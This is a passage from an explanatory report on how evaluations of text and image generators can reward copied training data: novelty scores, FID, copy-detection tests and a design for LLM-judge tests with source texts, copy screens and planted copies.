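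Shared ideas are also more likely than shared wording to be a coincidence. Researchers who read the same literature and work on the same problem often arrive at similar methods. In stories, a flatterer who tricks a vain victim is a common plot, so a matching plot alone can't show that a model copied its tale about the locksmith.

Small, arbitrary details are more useful evidence, because two independent studies might use the same method but are unlikely to report the same sample sizes and measurements. The PAN organisers tried searching for sources by matching numbers, which language models rarely change when paraphrasing. Only 17% of the sources appeared in the first ten results. Numbers may be more helpful in the comparison step, when the evaluator already has a candidate source and is checking whether the resemblance is accidental.

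## Can one score reward quality and penalise copying?

An evaluator can combine a judge's quality score for an answer with a measure of how much of it the model copied to get a single score. The main proposal of this kind gives an exact copy a score of zero, however good the text is. But a near-verbatim copy can still score higher than an original answer, and the results depend heavily on the n-gram length and corpus used to measure copying, so it is safer to report quality and copying separately.

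### The harmonic mean

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, start from the case of a novice judge who gives a poem high marks, unaware that the model copied it from its training data. In their method, the judge rates only quality. A program measures originality, which is the fraction of the answer's n-grams that do not occur in the training data. The final score, which they call novelty, is the harmonic mean of the two, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

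novelty = 2 × quality × originality ÷ (quality + originality)

Under an unweighted harmonic mean of quality and originality, an excellent answer that consists mostly of known phrases, with a quality of 0.9 and an originality of 0.1, scores 0.18. An answer with 0.6 on both scores 0.6. BERT-iBLEU uses a weighted version of this mean.

The team tested five models from the OLMo and Pythia families, whose training data anyone can search. One of them, OLMo-7B-Instruct, had been post-trained to follow instructions. The models answered 250 prompts in each of three tasks: completing a children's story, writing a line of poetry on request, and solving a practical problem with everyday objects. GPT-4o rated each answer's quality, and the team measured originality using n-grams of four, five and six words. The table compares two of the models with the reference answers in each dataset, for n = 5.

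| Task | Answers from | Quality | Originality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Dataset | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Stories | OLMo-7B | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Stories | OLMo-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Poetry | Dataset | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Poetry | OLMo-7B | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Poetry | OLMo-7B-Instruct | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Tool use | Dataset | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Tool use | OLMo-7B | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
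| Tool use | OLMo-7B-Instruct | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

(The last column averages the scores of individual answers, so it can't be calculated from the two averages beside it.)

The base model scored below the dataset on all three tasks, mainly because its answers were worse. The post-trained model scored above the dataset on stories and poetry. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories in that dataset, so the story result doesn't show that the model outperformed human writers.

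The formula needs a quality score because originality alone would have ranked the worst of OLMo-7B's stories first. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words, from 0.5 to 2 increased the stories' originality from 0.30 to 0.55 but lowered their quality from 0.74 to 0.28 because the text was degenerating. Novelty peaked at 0.48 between those temperatures and ended at 0.30.

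These figures come from the paper's first version, from April 2025. The revised version of October 2025, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, adds OLMo-2 models and better quality ratings. In it, the finding that models are less novel than human writers applies only to "some base LLMs". It also attributes the gains from larger models and post-training to quality, whereas the first version found that post-training improved originality too.

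To check the judge, two doctoral students in computer science rated 50 answers per task using the judge's rubrics. The judge's scores correlated with the students' average rating at 0.53 for stories, 0.61 for poetry and 0.62 for tool use, while the students' scores correlated with each other at 0.70 to 0.78. None of the rubrics mentions copying, so these figures don't show whether the judge or the students would have noticed a copy. The formula doesn't rely on the judge to detect copying, but errors in the judge's quality scores do affect its results.

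### How an edited copy scores

The lighthouse sentence, in which a copier replaced two of twelve words, shows what the formula misses. Suppose the source is in the training data, the altered phrases are not, and a judge rates the copy's quality at 0.9.

| n | Originality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

At every length, the copy beats the honest answer that scored 0.6. Its originality at n = 5 is also about twice the 0.36 of the children's stories in the dataset, which contain many stock phrases. Raising the required originality would therefore exclude those stories before the copy. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that an unseen n-gram may be a close paraphrase of one in the training data.

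The choice of n can also change which system scores higher. On stories, OLMo-7B scored 0.23 to the dataset's 0.21 at n = 4, but 0.66 to the dataset's 0.75 at n = 6. Originality also depends on which corpus is searched. The same dataset stories had an originality of 0.36 when compared with OLMo's training data and 0.52 when compared with Pythia's. This makes it difficult to compare models from different families fairly, even when both corpora are open.

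### Matching against web text

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, search web text instead of a model's own training data. Their Creativity Index is based on L-uniqueness, the share of an answer's words that fall outside any run of L or more words found in the corpus. The lighthouse copy has only one matching run of at least five words. That run is six words long, half the sentence, so the L-uniqueness is 0.5 when L is 5 or 6, and 1 when L is larger. The index sums these values over a range of L.

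L-uniqueness is stricter than Padmakumar and colleagues' measure, which gave the same copy 0.75 at n = 5. A second version of the index also matches runs of words with a similar meaning, so it should match "tallied" to "counted".

The researchers gave models the opening sentence of a human text and had them continue it as a novel, poem or speech. They then searched 900 million web documents for matches, after removing copies of the human texts so that those texts wouldn't score zero. The index was higher for human texts than for the models' by 52% for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches, or 66% on average. The human texts included popular poems and famous speeches, so the gap is weak evidence about ordinary writers. The models, such as ChatGPT and Llama 2, are also old.

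Even then, GPT-4 had learned from newer and private text that the web corpus lacked, which would have inflated its index. The team therefore replaced the corpus with text from three other models, and the human index came out 30% higher than GPT-4's. That comparison measures how much GPT-4's text resembles other models' text, so it can't reveal a passage that GPT-4 copied from a private source unless those models produced it too.

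In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, a different team (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the index on pairs of text sets that differed in creativity. They averaged the L-uniqueness values instead of adding them.

| Texts compared | More creative set | Less creative set |
|---|---|---|
| Human and machine-written stories | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Unconventional and conventional solutions to practical problems | 0.76 | 0.75 |
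| Accepted and rejected research papers | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The index separated only the stories, probably because it measures wording, and a clever use for a household object doesn't need unusual phrases. The story result may also reflect differences between human and machine prose more than differences in creativity. Changing the range of L from 5–7 to 5–11 could also alter the gap between two sets by a factor of two, and it raises the lighthouse copy's average from 0.67 to 0.86.

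### What expert writers call creative

An evaluator who rewards unseen n-grams assumes that they are a sign of quality. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Death of the Novel(ty)* with 26 professional writers, who read short passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and from language models. In 8,618 annotations, the writers marked whether an expression made sense on its own, fitted its context and seemed novel. Expressions that met all three conditions counted as creative. The researchers measured n-gram novelty by how surprising each expression was given the word sequences in the models' training data.

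Novel wording did predict creativity. An increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty nearly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative. Yet in about 91% of the annotations in the most novel quarter, the writer did not call the expression creative. Part of the reason is that creative expressions were rare overall, since writers marked an expression as novel in only 7% of annotations. The measure also missed good writing in plain words, such as "Even when you're here, you're not here", which was one of the creative expressions with the lowest n-gram novelty.

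In the human passages, n-gram novelty had no effect on whether an expression fitted its context. In those by OLMo-2, an increase of one standard deviation in novelty reduced the odds of fitting by about 38%. A writer marked GPT-5's phrase "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" as not fitting its passage, though it is certainly novel. The samples from GPT-5 and Claude were too small to establish whether the pattern holds for those models.

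In the blended score, the judge's quality rating is supposed to penalise awkward phrases that the originality measure rewards. But when Saakyan and colleagues had models search the passages for expressions that didn't fit, GPT-5 scored only 13.5 out of 100 on F1, a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. Random guessing scored 2.3. GPT-5 scored 41.3 on finding novel expressions. The quality rating may therefore miss some of the awkward phrases, although a judge can notice that a passage is poor without locating the fault.

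An evaluator could have judges rate originality as well, instead of searching a corpus, but their ratings may be a poor defence against copies of famous texts. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the more predictable a text was to the judging model, the higher its marks for originality and novelty tended to be, and memorised passages are highly predictable. An expression can also seem novel to a judge that doesn't know its source. On pairs of human and machine imitations of famous authors, GPT-5's count of novel expressions predicted experts' preferences slightly better than the Creativity Index did, but this comparison did not test copies.

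### Why studies disagree about post-training

Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same kind of model. Lu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training that rewards answers people prefer, lowered the Creativity Index by 30.1% on average. But in the table above, post-training raised OLMo-7B's originality on all three tasks.

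Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the corpus could explain the difference, since they searched the model's own training data and the other team searched the web. This is possible, but a larger corpus lowers the originality of both base and post-trained models. It would reverse their order only if the phrases the post-trained model uses most were common on the web but rare in its training data.

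The two studies also used different tasks. Lu and colleagues measured the effect on paragraphs of novels. Padmakumar and colleagues found their largest increase, from 0.41 to 0.71, on single lines of poetry, and a much smaller one, from 0.37 to 0.42, on stories. They also had only one pair of base and post-trained models.

A third difference is whether a match must be word for word. When Lu and colleagues also counted runs with similar meanings, the drop after RLHF shrank from 30.1% to 8.9%. They suspect that RLHF teaches models a style that people like, which makes their phrasing more uniform. *Un-Attributability* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared whole passages by meaning and found that post-training made the small SmolLM2 models more novel relative to their training data. This fits the idea that post-training affects wording and content differently, but the study also used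 different models and tasks. Applying all the measures to one set of answers would show which of these differences matters most.

### One number or two

A blended score doesn't show whether copying or poor quality lowered it. A quality of 0.9 with an originality of 0.45 gives a novelty of 0.6, and so does a quality of 0.45 with an originality of 0.9. The first answer is well written but may contain long copied passages, while the second is original but poor. An evaluator would want to check the first for copying but could mark the second down without that check.

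The formula also treats copying as a matter of degree. If a model recites a 100-word paragraph in a 1,000-word essay and the rest is new, originality is still about 0.9. If the essay's quality is also 0.9, its novelty is 0.9. That may be reasonable for a story where a few borrowed phrases do no harm. A pass-or-fail check is better for a task that forbids any copied passage.

Quality and originality often don't rise together, so combining their scores loses useful information. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on eight tasks and reported quality, novelty and diversity separately. Diversity here means how much a model varies its answers, so a model can be diverse without being original. Measures of novelty often correlated weakly or negatively with the other measures. A model's rank on a blended score would therefore depend on how the parts were weighted,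 and the harmonic mean weights quality and originality equally whether or not the task calls for it.

The blended score is still useful for comparing settings of a single model on the same task and corpus, as in the temperature experiment. Evaluators who publish it can also report each answer's quality and originality, the value of n and the name of the corpus. Readers can then apply a different weighting or look up the least original answers.

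## Do evaluations of image generators also reward copies?

Yes, a generator that only replays its training images gets a nearly perfect score on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual measure of image quality. Researchers have built separate tests for copying, but some of them also react to other things, and even recent studies mostly apply them to old or very small generators.

### How a neural network grades images

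FID relies on Inception-v3, a neural network that learned to recognise objects in photographs. One of its last layers turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers, or features, that describe what the image contains. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed comparing the features of real and generated images, and generated 50,000 images for the purpose. If m and C are the mean and covariance matrix of the generated images' features, and mᵣ and Cᵣ are those of the real images, then:

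FID = ‖m − mᵣ‖² + Tr(C + Cᵣ − 2(C × Cᵣ)^(1/2))

The first part measures how far apart the averages are, and the second measures how differently the features vary. (Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal.) Lower scores are better. For a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the real images average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and a generator's new images average 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The FID is then 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5. If the generator outputs the real images themselves, the means and standard deviations match, so the FID is 0.

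A generator that only replays its training images can still score well when its output is compared with photographs left out of training, because two large samples from the same source have nearly the same statistics. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020) tested this in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Compared with the test images, a GAN (generative adversarial network, a common type of generator at the time) scored 38.6 and the training set itself scored 5.63, where lower is better. On a small-format version of ImageNet, a much more varied collection, replaying just 1,024 training images was enough to beat a well-trained GAN.

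Their alternative was to train a new network to distinguish generated images from test images, and to use its success as the score. The network trains on about 25 million generated images, so it can learn to recognise the same 50,000 training images when they are replayed repeatedly. On this score, where lower is better, the GAN got 12.9 and the replayed training set got 14.7. The score can change with the software used, so different teams' results are hard to compare.

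FID has the same weakness as BLEU and the judge in the fable example: a grader that measures likeness doesn't distinguish a good new sample from a copy. But FID scores a whole set of images, while a text judge usually marks one answer at a time and could pass the same copied story repeatedly. A generator that returned one copied photograph 50,000 times would have a very poor FID because the images' features wouldn't vary. To score well by copying, it would have to copy many different images. Because FID is a single score for the whole set, it also doesn't identify the copies, so an evaluator can't simply remove them.

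FID can get worse when copying begins, if the reference images are much more varied than the training set. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) trained a generator on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and measured its FID against the whole collection. The score improved until the generator started to copy, then slowly worsened as the generated images became less varied. This change can warn someone who tracks FID during training, but a single final score wouldn't reveal it.

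In *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2026) replaced between 5% and 45% of a test set of medical scans with training images. FID improved as the share of copies rose. Rewarding copies is a serious error for a hospital that wants to share artificial scans instead of real ones, because each copy could expose a patient.

FID is still the most common measure for diffusion models, according to *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026).

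### Cheating in a dog-picture contest

Bai, Raffel and Lin (2021), in *On Training Sample Memorization*, describe a contest they ran on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The 924 teams had to generate pictures of dogs, and prize money was awarded by FID. The entries with the best FIDs memorised the training photographs. Some teams submitted the photographs with small alterations, and others built a GAN that learned to reproduce them one by one.

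The organisers had expected this and multiplied each FID by a penalty:

penalty = 1 ÷ (s + ε) if s is below a threshold, and 1 otherwise

Here s is the average distance from a generated image to its nearest training image, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An s of 0.05 makes the score about 20 times worse. The penalty caught most but not all of the cheating, and it also affected some honest entries, so the organisers still had to read the code of the top 1,000 submissions.

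Among 500 honest entries, FID and s had a correlation above 0.95, so generators with better scores produced images closer to the training photographs. Bai and colleagues took this as evidence of widespread unintentional memorisation. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because a better generator should produce images closer to all real photographs, including the ones it trained on. They reply that the correlation was also high among the top 100 entries, where people could hardly see a difference in quality. But they didn't measure how close new photographs of dogs would have been to the training set.

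### Comparing generated images with unseen photographs

That missing comparison is the basis of a test by Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator sets aside n real images that the generator didn't train on, and has the generator produce m images.
2. For each of these images, a program finds the distance to the nearest training image, usually in a feature space.
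3. It compares every generated image with every held-out image and counts the pairs, U, in which the generated image is further from the training set. If the generator has learned the true distribution, U should be about half of all pairs.
4. It converts the count into a number of standard deviations: Z = (U − mn/2) ÷ √(mn(m + n + 1)/12).

With 100 images of each kind, there are 10,000 pairs. If the generated image is further away in only 3,000 of them, Z is −4.9, which is very unlikely by chance. A strongly negative Z counts as copying, and a strongly positive Z means the generator's images are too far from the real ones.

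A generator may copy some kinds of image and do badly on others, and the two errors can cancel out. The program therefore sorts the images into groups of similar ones, calculates Z for each group and takes a weighted average, C_T. For one generator of handwritten digits, Z was −8.54 in one group and +3.30 in another. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) points out that this method still misses copying if the groups don't match the places where it occurs.

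Meehan and colleagues forced a simple generator to copy more and more closely, and FID hardly changed. They also applied the test to BigGAN, a leading generator of the period, on three ImageNet classes. At nearly every setting, its images were closer to the training set than real images were. But they had only 50 held-out images per class, so they could divide the images into only three groups.

Closeness to the training set proved a poor proxy for copying. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) collected 100,000 images from each of 41 generators and searched directly for copies. They found that most of the generators trained on CIFAR-10 had copied some training images almost pixel for pixel, but they found no conclusive case among those trained on three larger collections. They then checked whether C_T and two other measures of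 memorisation tracked the share of copies on CIFAR-10. C_T usually moved in the right direction, but the other two were inconsistent.

They also replaced the training images with test images, which the generators couldn't have memorised. A measure of memorisation should then have shown none, but C_T and AuthPct, two of the three measures, gave almost the same results as before. The third doesn't use training images, so they couldn't test it this way. Stein and colleagues concluded that none of the three was reliable and suggested that C_T mainly detects generators whose images aren't varied enough.

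Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, show why a test for copying can flag generators that haven't copied. A generator that sticks to typical images will be close to most real images, whether or not it trained on them. In a simulation, a generator that had never seen the training data produced points somewhat more concentrated than the real ones. The test gave Z = −9.8, which anyone using it would have read as blatant copying. The same test flagged ten of 24 small image generators that reproduced essentially nothing.

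Their solution is to mix the training and held-out images, relabel them at random and repeat the measurement, 199 times in their experiments. A generator that doesn't copy may still favour typical images, but it shouldn't favour the particular ones it trained on, so the result with the true labels should fall within the usual range of results with random labels. They combined this with a count of near-identical matches only. The combined test flagged all four generators that copied and none of the 24 others. It needs held-out images from the same source as the training set, ideally selected at random. A developer can arrange this, but an outsider often can't.

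### Searching for the original image

Evaluators usually look for individual copies by searching the training set with SSCD, a network that Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022) presented in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*. They built it to help photo-sharing platforms recognise banned images when people upload them again. During training, a program makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it, blurring it or adding an emoji. The network learns to give both versions similar lists of numbers and to give different images dissimilar ones. An ordinary embedding gives photographs of two different tigers similar lists, whereas SSCD should give them dissimilar ones.

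The evaluator calculates the cosine similarity between a generated image and each training image, and flags the generated image as a possible copy if any similarity is above a cut-off. Pizzi and colleagues designed SSCD to produce a shortlist for a second program to verify, but studies of image generators often use the cut-off alone to decide whether an image is a copy.

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) used SSCD to look for copying by Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. The model had trained on more than 2 billion captioned images from the web. They generated an image from each of 9,000 training captions and searched 12 million training images for matches. About 170 of the generated images, or 1.88%, had a similarity above 0.5 to a training image, and many of these contained obvious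 copying.

None of the generated images matched the picture its caption came from, so an evaluator who compared each image only with that picture would have found no copying. But some phrases triggered copies of unrelated pictures. When a prompt included "Canvas Wall Art Print", about 20% of the images contained the same sofa from the training data.

The 1.88% probably underestimates copying for those prompts, because the search covered less than 0.6% of the training data and missed, for example, a copy of *The Scream*. However, ordinary users' prompts may trigger less copying than captions from the training data. Like a text embedding, SSCD can overlook a single copied detail, so Somepalli and colleagues also used a method that compares parts of images.

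Repetition in the training data seems to encourage copying. The training images that Stable Diffusion had matched closely appeared 34.1 times on average in the collection searched, compared with 11.6 times for a random image. A small training set has a similar effect, as Majhi and Bagchi found when they trained small diffusion models on parts of CIFAR-10 and generated 500 images with each:

| Training images | Copies among 500 generated images |
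|---|---|
| 100 | 483 |
| 200 | 401 |
| 500 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 |

Training the 1,000-image model three times longer raised its count from 2 to 24, so a larger training set doesn't rule out copying.

### Disputed cut-offs

Studies use different similarity thresholds for counting an image as a copy. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) counts an image as memorised if its SSCD similarity is above 0.9 and as new if it is below 0.5. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) uses 0.85 for pictures of embryos, which all look rather alike.

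Most images can score between the memorised and new ranges. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) sorted 25,000 generated images by SSCD similarity and classed 2,881 as memorised, 5,104 as new and 17,015 as ambiguous. It excluded the ambiguous images when testing its detector, so its results apply only to the easiest third.

Pictures made from a template, such as posters with the same layout, cause errors in both directions. *Finding DoRI* (2025) uses a cut-off of 0.7 and notes that a memorised template can score too low because its minor details change. *MONET* (2026), which used SSCD to remove 5.22 million near-duplicates from a training set, reports that different images based on one template can score above 0.9. Someone looking for memorisation wants to catch a reused template, while someone cleaning a dataset may want to keep different images that share one.

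A relative rule avoids the need for a fixed similarity threshold. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) counts a generated image as memorised if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. This works for training images that occur only once. If the training set contains two identical copies of a photograph, both are equally close to the generated image, so the rule misses it, even though repeated photographs are the most at risk of being memorised.

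Newer detectors also rely on cut-offs that may work less well on images other than those used to set them. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) combines several kinds of image features and uses a cut-off of 0.938 because it gave the best accuracy on 200 copied pairs and 1,000 other pairs.

Much recent work still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 2.0, both from 2022. One example is *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026), which studies how to reduce copying. There appear to be no comparable figures for today's commercial generators, probably because outsiders can't search their training images.

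Majhi and Bagchi re-examined 61 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was supposed to have memorised, and replaced the fixed cut-off with a comparison against control images. When they ranked each image among random controls, they wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 images that the model hadn't memorised. A caption about a castle produces castles, which resemble the captioned castle more than they resemble a random picture. With controls that had gone through the same procedure, they confirmed 36 of the 61 while keeping the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

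The new test also gave different results for methods of preventing copying. Under the benchmark's cut-off, these methods roughly halved memorisation. Under the new test, adding random changes to the prompt made about two thirds of the confirmed copies undetectable, and the most effective method left none that the test could detect.

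## How should a test be set up so that copies do not pass?

An evaluator can make copies much less likely to pass by showing the judge the source text and checking for copying separately from the judge's verdict. The steps, in order, are:

1. Tell the tested model what it may copy.
2. Give the judge the source and ask it explicitly about copying.
3. Run a copy screen on every answer.
4. Add planted copies, whose correct mark is known, and count how many the judge accepts.
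5. Have humans check a sample of the accepted answers.
6. Report the score with and without the flagged answers.

Giving the judge the source is the only measure with direct experimental support. The rest are recommendations based on results from related tasks and on how language tests deal with memorised answers.

### What the model may copy

In the fable test, the instruction "Recall a different story with the same structure" leaves room for a model to treat the magpie and the jackal as a different story. A clearer version would be:

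> Recall an existing story that has the same structure as this fable but different events. You may retell or quote the story you recall. Do not retell the fable with other characters, objects or wording.

The second sentence protects a model that recites another old tale word for word, which this task allows.

A clear instruction won't stop all copying. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave ordinary writing tasks to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the text consisted of stretches of at least 50 characters that also appeared on the web. Prompts that encouraged creativity lowered the average, but the models still occasionally copied very long passages. The instruction is still worth including because the judge and the human markers need a rule to apply.

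### Showing the judge the fable

The best evidence for giving a judge the source comes from *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, which tested models on deliberately plagiarised proposals. Two models caught about 89% of them when the prompt included the source paper. From memory alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 1.3% and GPT-4o caught 32.7%, probably because GPT-4o had written the proposals. Since every proposal was a copy, these rates don't measure false alarms.

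Giving judges the source document also helps them catch factual errors. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three judges check claims with and without the document the claims were based on. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5. The best judge without the document scored 0.587, and the worst judge with it scored 0.775. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, so paying for a better judge did not make up for leaving out the document.

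No published experiment appears to have tested whether a rubric question about copying makes a judge reject more copied answers. The nearest evidence, from *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, is mixed. A note about reprints stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from accepting false claims but made little difference to two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4. When the reports had different wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 36% of the false claims despite a note that the reports were rewrites of one story.

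The original rubric for the fable test has one criterion:

> Mark the answer correct if it has the same structure as the fable.

A revised rubric could read:

> The fable appears below with numbered sentences.
>
> A. Is the answer a different story from the fable? It is not different if it tells the same events with other names, animals, objects or wording. A story from elsewhere counts as different, even if quoted word for word. If the answer is not different, quote the matching passages and give the numbers of the fable sentences they match.
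>
> B. Does the answer have the same structure as the fable?

A program marks the answer correct only if the judge says yes to both questions. The magpie story passes B and fails A.

Asking the judge to cite sentence numbers lets a human check a rejection quickly, and it may also prevent some false alarms. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source's sentences and required a citation for every complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge found almost as many real errors as before.

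Asking A and B in separate prompts is probably safer, since Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings influenced one another when it gave them in a single reply. But this doubles the number of model calls, and the extra call makes its own mistakes. If 20 of 200 answers are copies, and the call about copying catches 89% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other answers, it produces about 18 correct flags and 9 false ones.

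### Long, wrong and missing sources

A short source such as a fable fits easily into a prompt, but a judge may make poor use of a long one. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on summaries of long documents, giving the judge the document raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. An evaluator can instead send only the passages closest to the answer. In a question-answering test, the judge found 98% as many errors with the closest 11% of the source as with the whole source, though false alarms rose slightly.

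When the evaluator has to search for the source, the search may return the wrong text. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge an unrelated source of the same type and length, it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no source. It is therefore better to leave a doubtful search result out of the judge's prompt.

It may also be unwise to tell the judge that a search found nothing. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges that checked whether cited documents were still in force. When the judges saw a publisher's record that listed no replacement, they caught markedly fewer outdated citations than when they saw only the texts. This happened even when the record truthfully stated only that it listed no replacement. Labelling the record as incomplete largely solved the problem for three of the four judges, but also brought back their false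 alarms.

Adding a reference answer to the prompt can also cause errors. On news summaries, a judge given the article wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences, and 70% when it was also given a good human summary. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge treated anything missing from that summary as unsupported. In the fable test, a judge given the locksmith story as a reference might likewise reject good stories that don't resemble it. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer.

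### Why the copy screen is separate

A copy screen is a program that compares each answer with the fable, so it works even if the judge ignores the question about copying. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* offers some support for this. The note about reprints hardly affected phi4, but a program that showed it only one report from each group of copies cut the share of false claims phi4 accepted from roughly 60% to 9%. The share of true claims phi4 accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points.

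The screen works best on near-verbatim copies, though, so the judge's question is still needed to catch reworded ones. A program that matched five-word runs linked 92% of lightly edited news reprints to their originals, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. The evaluator also has to choose a cut-off that suits the length of the answers. A screen that searches the web will miss any source its index lacks.

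### How language tests screen answers

Language-testing companies have screened answers for years because some test-takers memorise them. Automated scoring systems typically check whether a response is fit to score before they score it, and flag problems such as off-topic, repetitive or memorised text (Hao, 2026, *AI-assisted Writing*).

*AutoESD* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that ETS developed for TOEFL essays. Several similarity measures pick out suspect essays, which human experts then review in a web application. *AutoSSD* (Fauss, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for spoken answers. It transcribes the recordings, removes punctuation and very common words, and compares every response with every other. With 10,000 test-takers, that is about 50 million pairs for one question. If the question is based on a reading passage or a lecture, the system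 also compares each response with that material.

When two responses are similar, both speakers have often memorised the same template, so the system can detect copying without having the source. An evaluator of AI models could also compare responses, and search for an original if two models answer the fable prompt with the same unusual story.

AutoSSD uses three measures. The last column shows their scores for a sentence about oil prices and a version with its two halves swapped.

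| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trigram cosine similarity | Three-word runs, with more weight on rare ones | 0.54 |
| Fuzzy similarity | Words in any order, allowing for small spelling differences | Over 0.99 |
| Match ratio | Twice the number of words in matching runs, divided by the total words in both texts | 0.47 |

Fuzzy similarity catches the reordering but also causes false alarms. For example, it gives a score of 0.76 when comparing a sentence about a dog called Rover playing ball in a park with a request for a ballpark figure on a Range Rover. AutoSSD therefore flags a pair only if its scores exceed the cut-offs on all three measures.

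Human experts then decide whether to cancel a score. Fauss and colleagues explain that the amount of similarity that counts as cheating depends on the question and the test's rules. Experts can also listen to the recording for signs that the speaker is reading aloud. On TOEFL tests from November 2022 to March 2023, they fully or partially canceled scores for 29% of flagged pairs on short opinion questions. On questions based on a passage or lecture, the rate was 48% for pairs of responses and 64% for responses that resembled the test material. The rate was lower for opinion questions mainly because many honest speakers had repeated words from the question.

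ETS set the cut-offs low to miss as few cheats as possible, and it accepts this many false alarms as a result. It doesn't know how many cheats it misses, because nobody reviewed the responses that the system didn't flag.

Samant and colleagues set Pearson's template detector to avoid false accusations. On 106 test essays, it flagged 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates and none of the other 51. People still check a sample of the flagged essays.

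Human markers can miss copying too. When Pearson had people read 4,000 responses twice, the two readings agreed only 77% of the time on whether a response used a template. Markers often gave a template the benefit of the doubt until they had seen it several times.

### Twenty planted copies

Planting copied text among the answers to be graded directly measures how often a judge accepts copies. The judge's overall agreement with humans can hide this weakness, and Alaofi and colleagues warn against relying on agreement alone. *TWIST* (Panda, 2026) cites an audit in which a popular judge set-up for the conversation test LoCoMo accepted 62.8% of deliberately wrong answers.

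Suppose the fable test has 200 fables. The evaluator writes copied answers for 20 of them, mixes these copies with the real answers, and excludes the copies from the tested model's score. The copies need to be about as long as real answers, because Yu and colleagues found that judges tend to mark down short passages even when the meaning is the same.

The evaluator also plants 20 honest answers that look like copies, such as a different old tale quoted in full or a new plot with a fox and a crow. Without them, a judge that rejected everything would seem perfect. Panda's benchmark tests systems that check whether a draft message contradicts earlier conversations, and it also includes harmless look-alikes. Simple search-based systems caught 76% to 97% of the real contradictions but also flagged 16% to 43% of the look-alikes.

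These invented results show how an evaluator might compare the two rubrics:

| Planted answers | Number | Original rubric accepts | Revised rubric accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable, word for word | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Names changed | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Names changed, sentences reordered | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Reworded throughout | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| All copies | 20 | 18 (90%) | 3 (15%) |
| Honest look-alikes | 20 | 19 (95%) | 17 (85%) |

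The revised rubric rejects 15 more copies, at the cost of two more honest answers.

Twenty items give only a rough estimate of each rate. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of items and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

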